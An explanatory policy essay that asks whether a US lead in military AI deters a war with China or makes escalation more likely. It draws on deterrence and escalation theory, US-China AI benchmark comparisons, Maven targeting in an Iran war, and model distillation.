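# Whether superior military AI deters great-power war or makes it more likely

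## The two opposing claims and the ideas needed to judge them

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does military and intelligence work that used to need human judgement, such as spotting a missile launcher in a satellite photograph or drawing up a list of targets. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both building it into their forces. Strategists disagree about how this affects the chance of war. Some argue that a rival will hesitate to attack a great power whose AI gathers more information and responds faster than the rival's own. Others argue that such a lead frightens the rival, produces false alarms and speeds up any crisis.

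"Superior" military AI can make a state better at intelligence, which means finding out what a rival is doing and assessing it, or better at response, which means deciding what to do and doing it. An AI advantage is a lead over a rival in either. A state can be good at one and bad at the other. A government might have excellent intelligence but need two days to agree on a response, or it might act within minutes on poor information, which is probably more worrying for its neighbours.

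Washington and Beijing are both drawn to each side of the argument. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes a trade-off that the two governments share. Both want to lead in AI. Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and AI is central to China's current five-year plan. But both also worry about how AI might affect decisions about nuclear weapons.

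### From sensor to action

AI is a technology that makes other things work, rather than a weapon in itself. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in comparing it to electricity. Saying that one power "is ahead in AI" therefore means little without specifying where that power uses it. Information leads to military force through five steps: sensor, analysis, recommendation, decision and action.

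In a hypothetical case, an American satellite takes a picture of a Chinese port opposite Taiwan that shows more ships than usual. The satellite is the sensor. AI can help at this step by choosing where to point the satellite next, or by discarding the thousands of pictures that show nothing of interest.

In analysis, software compares images of the ships with a year of earlier ones, adds data on radio traffic and fuel deliveries, and estimates whether this is an exercise or the start of an invasion. Recommendation uses that judgement to propose options, such as sending submarines, warning Taipei or waiting a day. A language model can draft the options, simulate how Beijing might respond to each, and rank them. AI that informs or advises a human decision without making it is called decision support.

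Next, a person decides what to do, though a government could hand that choice to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The temptation to do so is greatest when a response is needed within seconds, as in defence against missiles or cyberattacks. In the last stage, action, AI might steer a drone around enemy countermeasures or find a way into an enemy network.

The sensor and analysis steps belong to intelligence, and the rest belong to response. But the steps feed into each other, so an early mistake looks like a fact in later steps. If the software has counted fishing boats as landing craft, every option on the commander's screen will be a response to an invasion that isn't happening.

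AI is already used in this chain. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude in Operation Epic Fury. It accessed Claude through the Maven Smart System, a military platform made by the software company Palantir.

### Deterrence, retaliation and stability

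Deterring an adversary means persuading it not to do something it might otherwise do. In the strategist Thomas Schelling's classic account, which Lonergan summarises, this takes both a threat and an assurance. The adversary has to know which act the threat applies to, believe the threat, and care about what it would lose. It also has to believe that it will be safe if it holds back, because a state that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason for restraint. People easily forget this last condition, and much of the argument about AI depends on it.

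The threat can take two main forms. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it look likely to fail. According to The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015), the defender needs enough lethal force in or near the likely place of attack to show that victory would be impossible or hard to achieve. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker afterwards, even if the attack succeeds. Troop movements can signal either threat. *Deterring Russia and Iran*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, links the ability to reinforce quickly with denial and extra strike forces with punishment.

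An AI advantage could support either denial or punishment. Spotting an invasion fleet while it is still loading helps with denial because the attacker loses surprise. Faster targeting helps with denial if the missiles are aimed at ships in the Taiwan Strait, and with punishment if they are aimed at something else Beijing values.

The heaviest punishment one nuclear power can threaten against another is nuclear retaliation, and the threat works only if its weapons would survive an attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. States protect it largely by hiding the weapons on submarines and on missile launchers carried by trucks and trains. An analysis from the Modern War Institute at West Point calls this survivability one of the structural pillars of mutually assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy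 the other no matter who fires first. AI that could track the hidden weapons would make them less likely to survive.

Strategic stability means that neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains that rivals in this situation can still go to war, but only deliberately, because at least one of them sees no other way to protect a core interest. Without stability, rivals can end up in a war that neither wanted, because each fears what will happen if the other strikes first.

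### Three ways a conflict grows

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND monograph, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. One side can therefore escalate without knowing it. In 1995 NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target in Bosnia because the missiles suited the job, and did not realise that Serb leaders would see the new weapon as a major step up in the war.

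Escalation is deliberate when a state crosses a threshold more or less knowingly, expecting to gain by it. Germany did this in the First World War when it began sinking ships without restriction in the hope of strangling the British war economy. (It miscalculated. Britain fought on, and the United States entered the war far sooner than Berlin had expected.)

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately but fails to foresee the effect on the other side. In late 1950, United Nations forces drove the North Korean army out of the South and pushed on into the North. Policymakers had dismissed a suggestion that this might bring China into the war. China had tried to signal that it would fight, but did so too subtly and did not realise that the United States had missed the message. China sent in its army, and the war went on for two more years.

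Accidental escalation results from an act that nobody intended. On 24 August 1940, for example, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

The main reason to distinguish the three kinds of escalation is that they need different remedies. A threat can stop deliberate escalation because it can influence a government's choice. It cannot stop a government that does not realize it is escalating; that government needs this information first. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, well-trained operators and clear orders at the front line.

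Real cases can mix these kinds of escalation. A leader who strikes back after a false report of an attack has chosen to escalate, but only because of an error. *Dangerous Thresholds* places this close to accidental escalation. An AI warning system could cause such a case by reporting an attack that hadn't happened.

### The two claims

Those who think superior AI deters war argue that an attacker needs surprise, speed, or at least a period of confusion on the other side. If a power's AI can detect an attack being prepared and respond before the preparations are complete, they say, its rival has none of these advantages and cannot find a plan that would work.

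American defence officials and the firms that supply them hold this view. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in August 2026 that the aim was to win a battle before it began and to use AI for deterrence, according to a Russian state media report that cites the Pentagon's website (Aleshin, 2026, *В Пентагоне уверены, что с помощью ИИ США сможет выиграть битвы*). Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, told Axios that a commander using Palantir's software will be ahead of the adversary and able to predict the adversary's actions, and that the most important thing the company does is prevent war (Stocktwits, *Alex Karp Says Palantir’s Most Important Mission Is To 'Prevent Wars'*).

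Palantir went further in April 2026, when it published a 22-point manifesto drawn from a book by Karp and a colleague, Nicholas Zamiska. *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises its argument that the next era of deterrence will rest on AI. The German broadcaster DW quotes the manifesto's line "The atomic age is ending." The argument doesn't need that line and is stronger without it, because AI could discourage an invasion while nuclear weapons continue to discourage nuclear war.

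Better intelligence might also keep the peace without any threat. Deterrence is more likely to fail when states misread each other, so Lonergan sees a benefit in AI that helps a government judge its rival's capabilities and intentions correctly, as long as the algorithms are reliable and their data is not too biased.

The opposing case is that superior military AI makes war more likely because of how the rival reacts. A power that falls behind fears that it can no longer hide its weapons or keep pace in a crisis. It therefore readies its forces to fire sooner, gives more tasks to its own AI systems, and assumes the worst about ambiguous moves. There are then more systems that can make errors, and both sides have less time to catch them.

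Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, holds a broad form of this view. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he expects international security to become "intrinsically more dangerous" over the next 15 years. He attributes this to structural changes that don't depend on any one country's policy. One is that AI helps militaries track and destroy targets that used to survive by moving. The Chinese government took a similar official position in a 2021 paper on military AI, quoted by Lonergan, where it warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and of escalating conflicts. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, uses Cold War thinking to ask whether AI raises the risk of inadvertent escalation.

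Some of these parties have a stake in the answer. Palantir sells military AI software, and China competes with the United States, which buys it. These interests are a reason to examine the arguments closely, but they do not make either argument wrong.

The second claim also needs careful wording. As the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) points out, truly inadvertent wars, which break out without policymakers' authorisation, are rare. The version worth testing is therefore that leaders might authorise a war in a hurry because of something that was false or that they misunderstood, not that machines might start one by themselves.

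### Why both can be true

The claim that superior military AI deters war is mostly about attacks that a government plans and weighs before deciding whether to launch them, while the claim that it makes war more likely is mostly about wars that grow out of a crisis. Both claims can be true, because the same advantage can make a planned war less likely and an unplanned one more likely.

Fast retaliation that is hard to block makes a threat more believable. But Lonergan notes that if it comes so fast that nobody can call it off, the assurance that Schelling thought essential begins to fail, because the adversary can no longer count on restraint being rewarded. Weapons and agents that act on their own create the same problem.

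Knowing more about a rival can also make war either less or more likely. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, observe that a state that knows little about its surroundings may attack out of fear, while one that knows a great deal may attack because it is confident of winning. The former officials and other experts they interviewed warned of shrinking decision times and of "riskless warfare", meaning war that seems to carry little risk for the side waging it.

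The trade-off predates modern AI. *Dangerous Thresholds* warned that steps to deter deliberate escalation may raise the risk of accidents that provoke escalation. Conversely, steps to reassure a rival may signal a reluctance to fight and so invite deliberate escalation.

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that without an AI advantage the chance of a planned attack over ten years is 4 per cent and the chance of an unplanned war is 1 per cent, or about 5 per cent in all. The advantage halves the chance of a planned attack to 2 per cent. If it also raises the chance of an unplanned war to 4 per cent, the total rises to about 6 per cent, so the advantage has made war more likely even though it deterred planned attacks. If it raises the chance of an unplanned war to only 2 per cent, the total falls to about 4 per cent. In both cases the advantage deters planned attacks and makes unplanned war more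 likely, so showing that either effect exists does not settle the matter without comparing their sizes.

The sizes may also change over time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the optimists and the pessimists could each be right at different points in a technology's life. Early on, users tend to trust it too much and stop looking for its errors (automation bias). Later it may work better than they believe.

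### The tests, in order

For a particular pair of powers, the argument comes down to eight questions:

1. Who is ahead, at which steps of the chain, and for how long?
2. Does the lead make an attacker hesitate? The rival has to know about it, and it has to spoil the attack that the rival is actually considering.
3. Does the lead threaten the rival's second-strike capability?
4. Does it tempt either side to attack first, the weaker before the gap widens or the stronger while the gap lasts?
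5. Could false intelligence, made or passed on by AI, start a crisis?
6. Once a crisis has begun, could automated or AI-advised responses make it grow?
7. Do the limits that governments and companies put on military AI change any of these answers?
8. Can agreements between the rivals reduce the danger that remains?

The question of who is ahead comes first because the next three depend on it. If neither power has a real lead, neither has an advantage it could use to deter the other or fear losing. The fifth and sixth questions would still need answers, since evenly matched powers can both have software that makes mistakes.

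## Measuring who is ahead, in what, and for how long

A testable claim about an AI advantage specifies the task, the rival, the size of the lead and how long it should last. An example is the claim that, for the next year, American forces will be able to find Chinese warships near Taiwan several hours sooner than Chinese forces can find American ones. An exercise could prove that claim wrong, and analysts can identify what might end the lead, such as more Chinese satellites.

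Four things go into such a claim, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another:

- the best AI model its laboratories have
- what its armed forces have fielded, meaning put into the hands of units that use it
- the data and sensors that feed the system
- how far commanders rely on it

A model that no unit can use gives no military advantage. Even a fielded system gives little if its newest picture of a port is two days old or if officers ignore its output.

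### The gap between the best models

Some people in the Trump administration oppose slowing AI development because they fear losing the roughly six-month lead they believe the United States has over China, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, an August 2026 New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. American experts quoted in the article say China is perhaps six months or less behind in models, but probably years behind in making advanced chips.

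Independent measurements put China's lag behind the United States at close to six months. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores on many tests, or benchmarks, into one index. By that index, American developers have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months for leading Chinese models, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

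So the officials' figure is a fair average for the general ability of released models. But in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains that "six months" can mean two things. A backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had what the laggard has now, while a forward-looking gap is how long the laggard will take to reach what the leader has now. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July, scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forward-looking gap was longer. On current trends, Moonshot and Z.ai would each match Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in late December 2026, nearly nine months after its April launch. A planner who wants to know how long a lead will last needs the forward-looking gap, but it is a forecast, and the plausible range for Z.ai ran from under seven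 months to more than twelve.

The gap also depends heavily on the task. These are some of CAISI's scores, in per cent, for GLM-5.2 and for whichever American model did best on each test:

| Task | GLM-5.2 | Best American score |
|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
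| Building attacks from known software flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 |

The near-tie in mathematics may only mean that the questions are too easy to separate these models. In cyberattack, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February, which put it only about four months behind. But American models had improved so fast in between that its score was well under half that of Mythos Preview, so a few months can be a large lead when progress is that quick.

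Kimi K3 caused the same confusion on a bigger stage. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited rankings in which it beat the leading American models at front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. A week later UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a different picture. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Given 41 known flaws in browser software, it never got as far as running code of its choice on the target, which the best American models managed in about 20 cases. (The simulated network had no defenders, so even the American results are some way from a real attack.)

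### From the laboratory to the force

Access to the best models is necessary for a military edge but not sufficient, argues Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*. The armed forces must also integrate, test and deploy them. A rough sum shows how much that matters:

lead in the field = lead in the laboratory + rival's fielding delay − own fielding delay

Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead, American forces take nine months to deploy a new model, and Chinese forces take three. The American lead in deployed models is then 6 + 3 − 9 = 0 months. If the American delay falls to one month, the lead becomes eight months. These delays are invented, but they show how ordinary bureaucracy can cancel a six-month lead in models.

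A Pentagon official told the New York Times that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. That is probably close to the best case, and units still have to learn to use a model after it is connected to a network. A military can also stop using models it has already fielded. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over usage restrictions in February 2026, shortly before the war with Iran began. Central Command still used Claude in the war, but the Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's tools in the Maven Smart System. The National Security Agency (NSA) kept experimental access to Mythos because its officials thought it too useful to lose. So for part of 2026 the United States had the best models but barred much of its military from using some of them.

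More than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

There is no comparable public figure for China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, reports documented state use of DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, but only indirect state ties for Moonshot. State use could be civilian, such as a city government's help desk. The PLA has little reason to announce its user numbers at a trade conference, so its silence is weak evidence that it is behind. Any confident figure for the American lead in fielded AI therefore relies on a guess about China's use.

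### How Chinese firms tracked American forces

The American lead looks least secure in data and sensors. Chinese companies published the positions of American forces before and during the Iran war, according to *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces*, an April 2026 Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. One of the companies, MizarVision, holds the certification required to supply the PLA. It uses AI to identify ships, aircraft and missile defences in satellite images, and appears to combine these with the position signals that ships and aircraft broadcast. Images credited to the firm showed two American carrier groups heading to the Middle East, and the number and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

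A second firm, Jing'an Technology, said it had cross-checked ship and flight data to follow more than 100 American warships and record over 100,000 movements. It also released, and later deleted, what it called a recording of communications between two B-2 stealth bombers.

American officials and former analysts doubted that these firms could intercept the communications of stealth aircraft. Other analysts noted that MizarVision says it saw the American build-up "months in advance" of the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, yet the operation caught Beijing off guard. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks Chinese intelligence feels under pressure after such failures, and that having companies boast about what they can see is one way to deal with that pressure.

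These doubts apply more to some claims than to others. Counting aircraft parked at an airbase is plausible, and anyone with a similar picture can check the count. The claim of listening to a B-2 is much larger and has much weaker support. The ability that would matter most near Taiwan, following a moving ship closely enough to aim at it, falls between the two. A picture taken hours ago is not enough for that, and a person familiar with MizarVision's platform said it had no real-time access to American imagery.

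How long this ability would last depends partly on where MizarVision gets its images. Some appear to come from American and European satellite companies, though Vantor, one of the American companies, says it does not sell to Chinese entities. In a war, Washington could try to cut off that supply, but it would find it harder to cut off China's own Jilin satellites, from which MizarVision is thought to buy many of its images.

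### How far commanders rely on it: the Iran war

American commanders relied heavily on AI in Iran. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days (Breaking Defense, 2026), or about 340 a day.

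Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, made a more modest comparison. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes him describing the opening as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq. If the United States could already strike at half this scale in 2003, then AI has mostly saved labour. For example, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

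Cooper also says that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, but they may still depend on the software when they do. One way to measure that reliance is to ask what would happen if Maven went down for a day. A headquarters that still had 2,000 trained people could slowly return to the old method, while one that had cut its staff to 20 could not. A rival who knew about those cuts would have good reason to attack the software first.

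### How a lead shrinks

The cheapest way to catch up in models is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs no access to the stronger model's inner workings and skips much of the costly trial and error that went into building it.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, of distilling US AI models since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation the core of these firms' strategy. According to SCSP, Anthropic alone attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese firms.

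China's foreign ministry called the charges "groundless". Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, offers another explanation for the narrow gap: Chinese laboratories were short of chips, so they found ways to run the central calculation in a language model with perhaps a tenth of the computing power. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores can't show whether a result comes from copying or good engineering.

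Events in November offer better evidence of how much Chinese developers rely on copying American models. OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder, and Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly for that reason, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One delayed model is weak evidence, but if other Chinese developers also fall behind while American releases continue, copying accounted for much of Chinese developers' progress.

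Open-weight models also erode a lead, because their developers publish the trained model and anyone with enough computers can download it and run it privately. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Any well-equipped military, including Russia's or Iran's, therefore need not be more than roughly four months behind in models. A supplier also can't withdraw a model that has been downloaded, which may matter to the Pentagon after its year with Anthropic.

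tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, add smuggled chips and espionage to the list. Theft could be the most sudden of these routes, since a stolen copy is the model itself, where distillation yields an imitation. Chips matter even after both sides have equally good models, because they determine how many copies each side can run at once. Here the American lead is larger and slower to erode: the United States has 74 per cent of the world's computing power, according to a White House report that Osmonbekov cites. Smuggling reduces that lead, and so does renting American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if new US export controls cut off its overseas computing entirely.

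None of these routes copies everything. Distillation cannot copy a model its developer has not released, the classified data a military feeds into it, or the habits a staff forms by using the system in a war.

### Two mistakes to watch for

A lead on AI benchmarks is not the same as a lead on the battlefield. The clearest sign that someone has confused the two is an argument based only on rankings, with no named military system, unit or task. Another is a score that the developer measured itself. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two recent Claude models in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than an older Claude on a test that CAISI had kept private. A third sign is a percentage with no explanation of what it measures. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, reports a gap of about 3 per cent, which sounds like a tie, but the same models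 can also be described as six months apart, which sounds like a lead.

Even a real lead in the field may not produce the result its owner wants. The United States had an enormous lead over Iran, yet *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". So it is worth asking what the strikes achieved when someone cites the number of targets struck as proof of superiority.

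The other mistake is to assume that a lead in one function covers them all. People who make it usually call a country "ahead" without saying in what. They also use evidence about one step of the chain to support a conclusion about another, such as citing a good cyberattack score as a reason to think a country can find submarines. Between the United States and China, the public evidence supports an American lead in general models, a clearer one in cyberattack, and a large one in computing power. It shows heavy American use of AI for targeting, but gives little indication of whether the PLA can do the same. It doesn't show who is ahead in tracking the other side's ships and aircraft.

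## Testing whether the advantage makes an attacker hesitate

An American lead of several hours in finding warships near Taiwan would prevent an invasion only if China's leaders knew about it, believed in it and dropped their plan because of it.

### How a lead could deter

The argument begins with early warning, which takes away the attacker's surprise. An invasion force has to gather ships, fuel, ammunition and blood supplies, and AI might recognise the preparations sooner than human analysts. Taiwan could then call up reserves and lay mines, and the United States could move submarines, before the first landing craft sailed.

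Better targeting and defence lower the attacker's chance of success even when everyone knows the attack is coming. Software that can tell a troop ship from a decoy lets the defender use its limited stock of missiles on real troop ships. Software that predicts which incoming missiles will hit something valuable lets the defender save its interceptors for those.

An attacker facing a faster response cannot hope for a quick victory. Attackers often plan for a fait accompli, in which they seize territory before anyone can react. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) models the choice this leaves the other state, which can accept the loss or go to war to reverse it. If the defender is already sinking ships during the crossing, the attacker cannot force that choice and has to plan for a long war, which it may not want.

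Palantir's executives argue that military technology deters war. In 2024 Alex Karp asked whether Americans were "tough enough to scare our adversaries so we don't go to war" (Fortune, 2024). In November 2026 he told a podcast that people who oppose war should want a strong military, and that the United States would be crushed if it gave up military AI while its adversaries kept building it, according to the Russian state outlet RT en Español's *CEO de Palantir* (2026). These remarks concern strength in general and don't identify an attack that Palantir's software would defeat, so they can't be tested as they stand.

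In *America needs AI manufacturing speed to prevent global conflict and outpace adversaries* (2026), Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Karp's company, calls the factory floor the other element of deterrence, because a country has to be able to make its weapons fast enough. An article in War on the Rocks similarly warns that people can overstate the value of better decisions, since weapons still have to damage or destroy their targets. A commander with a perfect list of 400 target ships but only 100 missiles will leave at least 300 ships afloat.

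The national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed for OpenAI's February 2026 paper were much more guarded than Karp. They emphasized how little anyone knows and how slowly armed forces adopt new tools. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Pruet and colleagues treat AI's effect on deterrence, whether by denial or by punishment, as dependent on unanswered technical questions. Their interviews therefore offer weak support for the claim that an AI lead deters.

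### The attacker's sum

A simple formula shows what the lead has to achieve. Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds, G the gain from success, L the loss from failure and V the value of not attacking. The attacker goes ahead if

pG − (1 − p)L > V

which is the same as

p > (V + L) / (G + L)

Suppose G is 100, L is 60 and V is 0. The break-even chance of success is then 60/160, or 0.375. If the attacker estimates its chance of success at 0.5, an attack is worth 50 − 30 = 20, so it attacks. If a defender's AI lowers that estimate to 0.35, an attack is worth 35 − 39 = −4, so the attacker does not attack.

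A cut to 0.40 would have left the attack worth 4, which is still more than nothing. A much larger cut, from 0.8 to 0.5, would also have failed. The lead therefore has to push the attacker below its break-even point, and an impressive improvement in the defender's software may not do that. The break-even point also moves with things that have nothing to do with AI:

| Change from the first example | Break-even chance | Attack at 0.35? |
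|---|---|---|
| None (G = 100, L = 60, V = 0) | 0.375 | No |
| Success is worth twice as much (G = 200) | 0.23 | Yes |
| Failure costs half as much (L = 30) | 0.23 | Yes |
| Failure costs twice as much (L = 120) | 0.55 | No |
| Holding back is itself costly (V = −20) | 0.25 | Yes |

Doubling the loss from failure would have deterred the attacker even at its original 0.5 chance of success. A threat of punishment can therefore deter an attacker, as denial can, if the attacker believes the threat. The bottom row shows a rival that fears what will happen if it waits.

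The formula can also show how warning lowers p. Suppose that an attack has a 0.7 chance of success if it achieves surprise and 0.2 if it doesn't, and that the attacker has a 0.6 chance of achieving surprise. Its overall chance of success is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5

If better intelligence halves the chance of surprise, the sum becomes

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35

which is enough to deter in the first example. But this relies on the large gap between 0.7 and 0.2. Suppose instead that the defender has few weapons, or its allies won't fight, so that the attacker has a 0.65 chance even without surprise. Halving the chance of surprise then lowers p only from 0.68 to about 0.67. Warning deters when the defender can do something with it.

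### Why a software lead is hard to see

Every number in the formula is the attacker's own estimate. If American AI has cut China's true chance of success to 0.35 but Beijing still thinks it is 0.5, Beijing attacks and probably loses, so the American lead helps to win the war but does not prevent it.

Missiles are fairly easy to show to a rival. Satellites can photograph silos, and a test launch gives other countries a good idea of a missile's range. But a photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the computers inside are running an advanced targeting system or ordinary business software, and an update could change what they run overnight. Pruet and colleagues note that a rival may find it essentially impossible to see advances made inside a small data centre. Major scientific advances used to need many people and huge investments, which gave other states some idea of what was coming.

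Even the leading power's officials find AI hard to judge. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. If people in Washington with access to the systems are this unsure, officials in Beijing probably can't guess any better what those systems can do.

Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI output a country can sustain and how long it would take to turn its computers over to national purposes in an emergency. A rival could estimate some of this from outside, because data centres are large and use a great deal of power. It would still learn little about whether a headquarters in the Pacific can use that computing power.

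Fearon shows why Washington might achieve nothing by simply telling Beijing how good American AI is. If a state loses nothing by making a claim, it will make whichever claim gets it the best deal, true or not, so its rival learns nothing from what it says. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

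A signal is more convincing if a weaker or less determined state would not want to send it. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and stationing forces abroad. An equivalent for AI might be to withdraw some patrol ships and rely on software to spot trouble in time, which would be foolish without good software. However, the withdrawal might also look like a loss of interest in Taiwan. A state can also send such a signal by using its system in a real war. Chinese officers have presumably studied the American use of Maven against Iran, but they can learn less from it about how Maven would perform against a navy as large as their own.

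### Concealing or revealing a capability

Proving that a capability exists can stop it from working. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, distinguish ordinary weapons, which still work after an enemy learns about them, from clandestine capabilities, which may not. Their title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country. The machine deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet told anyone about it.

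In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring then gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to regain even part of its advantage. If the United States had announced the capability in order to deter the Soviets, it would have risked the same loss.

Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defence, described the Pentagon's policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." Green and Long recommend choosing between the two by considering how unusual the capability is and how easily the adversary could counter it. They put CANOPY WING at one extreme. This was an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces.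 The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the United States had good reason to keep the programme secret.

The American ability to listen to Soviet air-defence radio was at the other extreme. The Reagan administration revealed it in 1983 to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Other methods could do a similar job, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. Green and Long similarly conclude in a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, that in practice states are more likely to signal a secret capability when it could be duplicated and when the adversary may struggle to respond.

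Military AI contains both kinds. The speed of an American targeting system is probably safe to advertise, because China can't slow American staff by patching its own equipment. But if Washington revealed a way into a particular Chinese network, the PLA could close it within days. Disclosure could also make what AI learns from a rival's habits useless. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces through patterns in the way they operate. If Washington revealed that a certain pattern of fuel deliveries always comes before a Chinese exercise, the PLA would change its deliveries.

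Deterrence based on a fragile secret is therefore temporary. Suppose that a demonstration cuts the attacker's estimate of its chances from 0.5 to 0.35, and that after a year the attacker finds a countermeasure that restores half the difference. This raises its estimate to 0.425, above the break-even point of 0.375. The year of peace might be well worth having, but the defender then needs something new to demonstrate.

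Deception can sometimes avoid the problem. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked, but fed them false information about how. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft as cases of how a government can choose what to show a rival. The AI equivalent would be to publish the results of an exercise but not the data or methods behind them, though a suspicious rival might then wonder whether the exercise was rigged.

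Some advantages can't deter even in principle. Pruet and colleagues use the word "trap" for a military move that looks attractive until a planner thinks far enough ahead. If AI lets one side plan ten decisions ahead and the other only six, the first can set traps that the second cannot avoid. These traps might win a campaign, but an attacker that can't see them won't count them when deciding whether to attack.

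### What better information does to bargaining

The attacker's expected-value calculation leaves out negotiation. Fearon argues that a positive expected value from attacking does not fully explain a war, because fighting harms both sides and they could avoid that harm by agreeing beforehand to a settlement that reflects the likely result.

In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each state $20 and give each a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting, which leaves a $40 range of possible deals. But if they disagree about their strength so much that each is certain it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

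Better information can therefore remove a cause of war. If AI helps both governments judge realistically who would win, they can find deals they had missed because they were overconfident.

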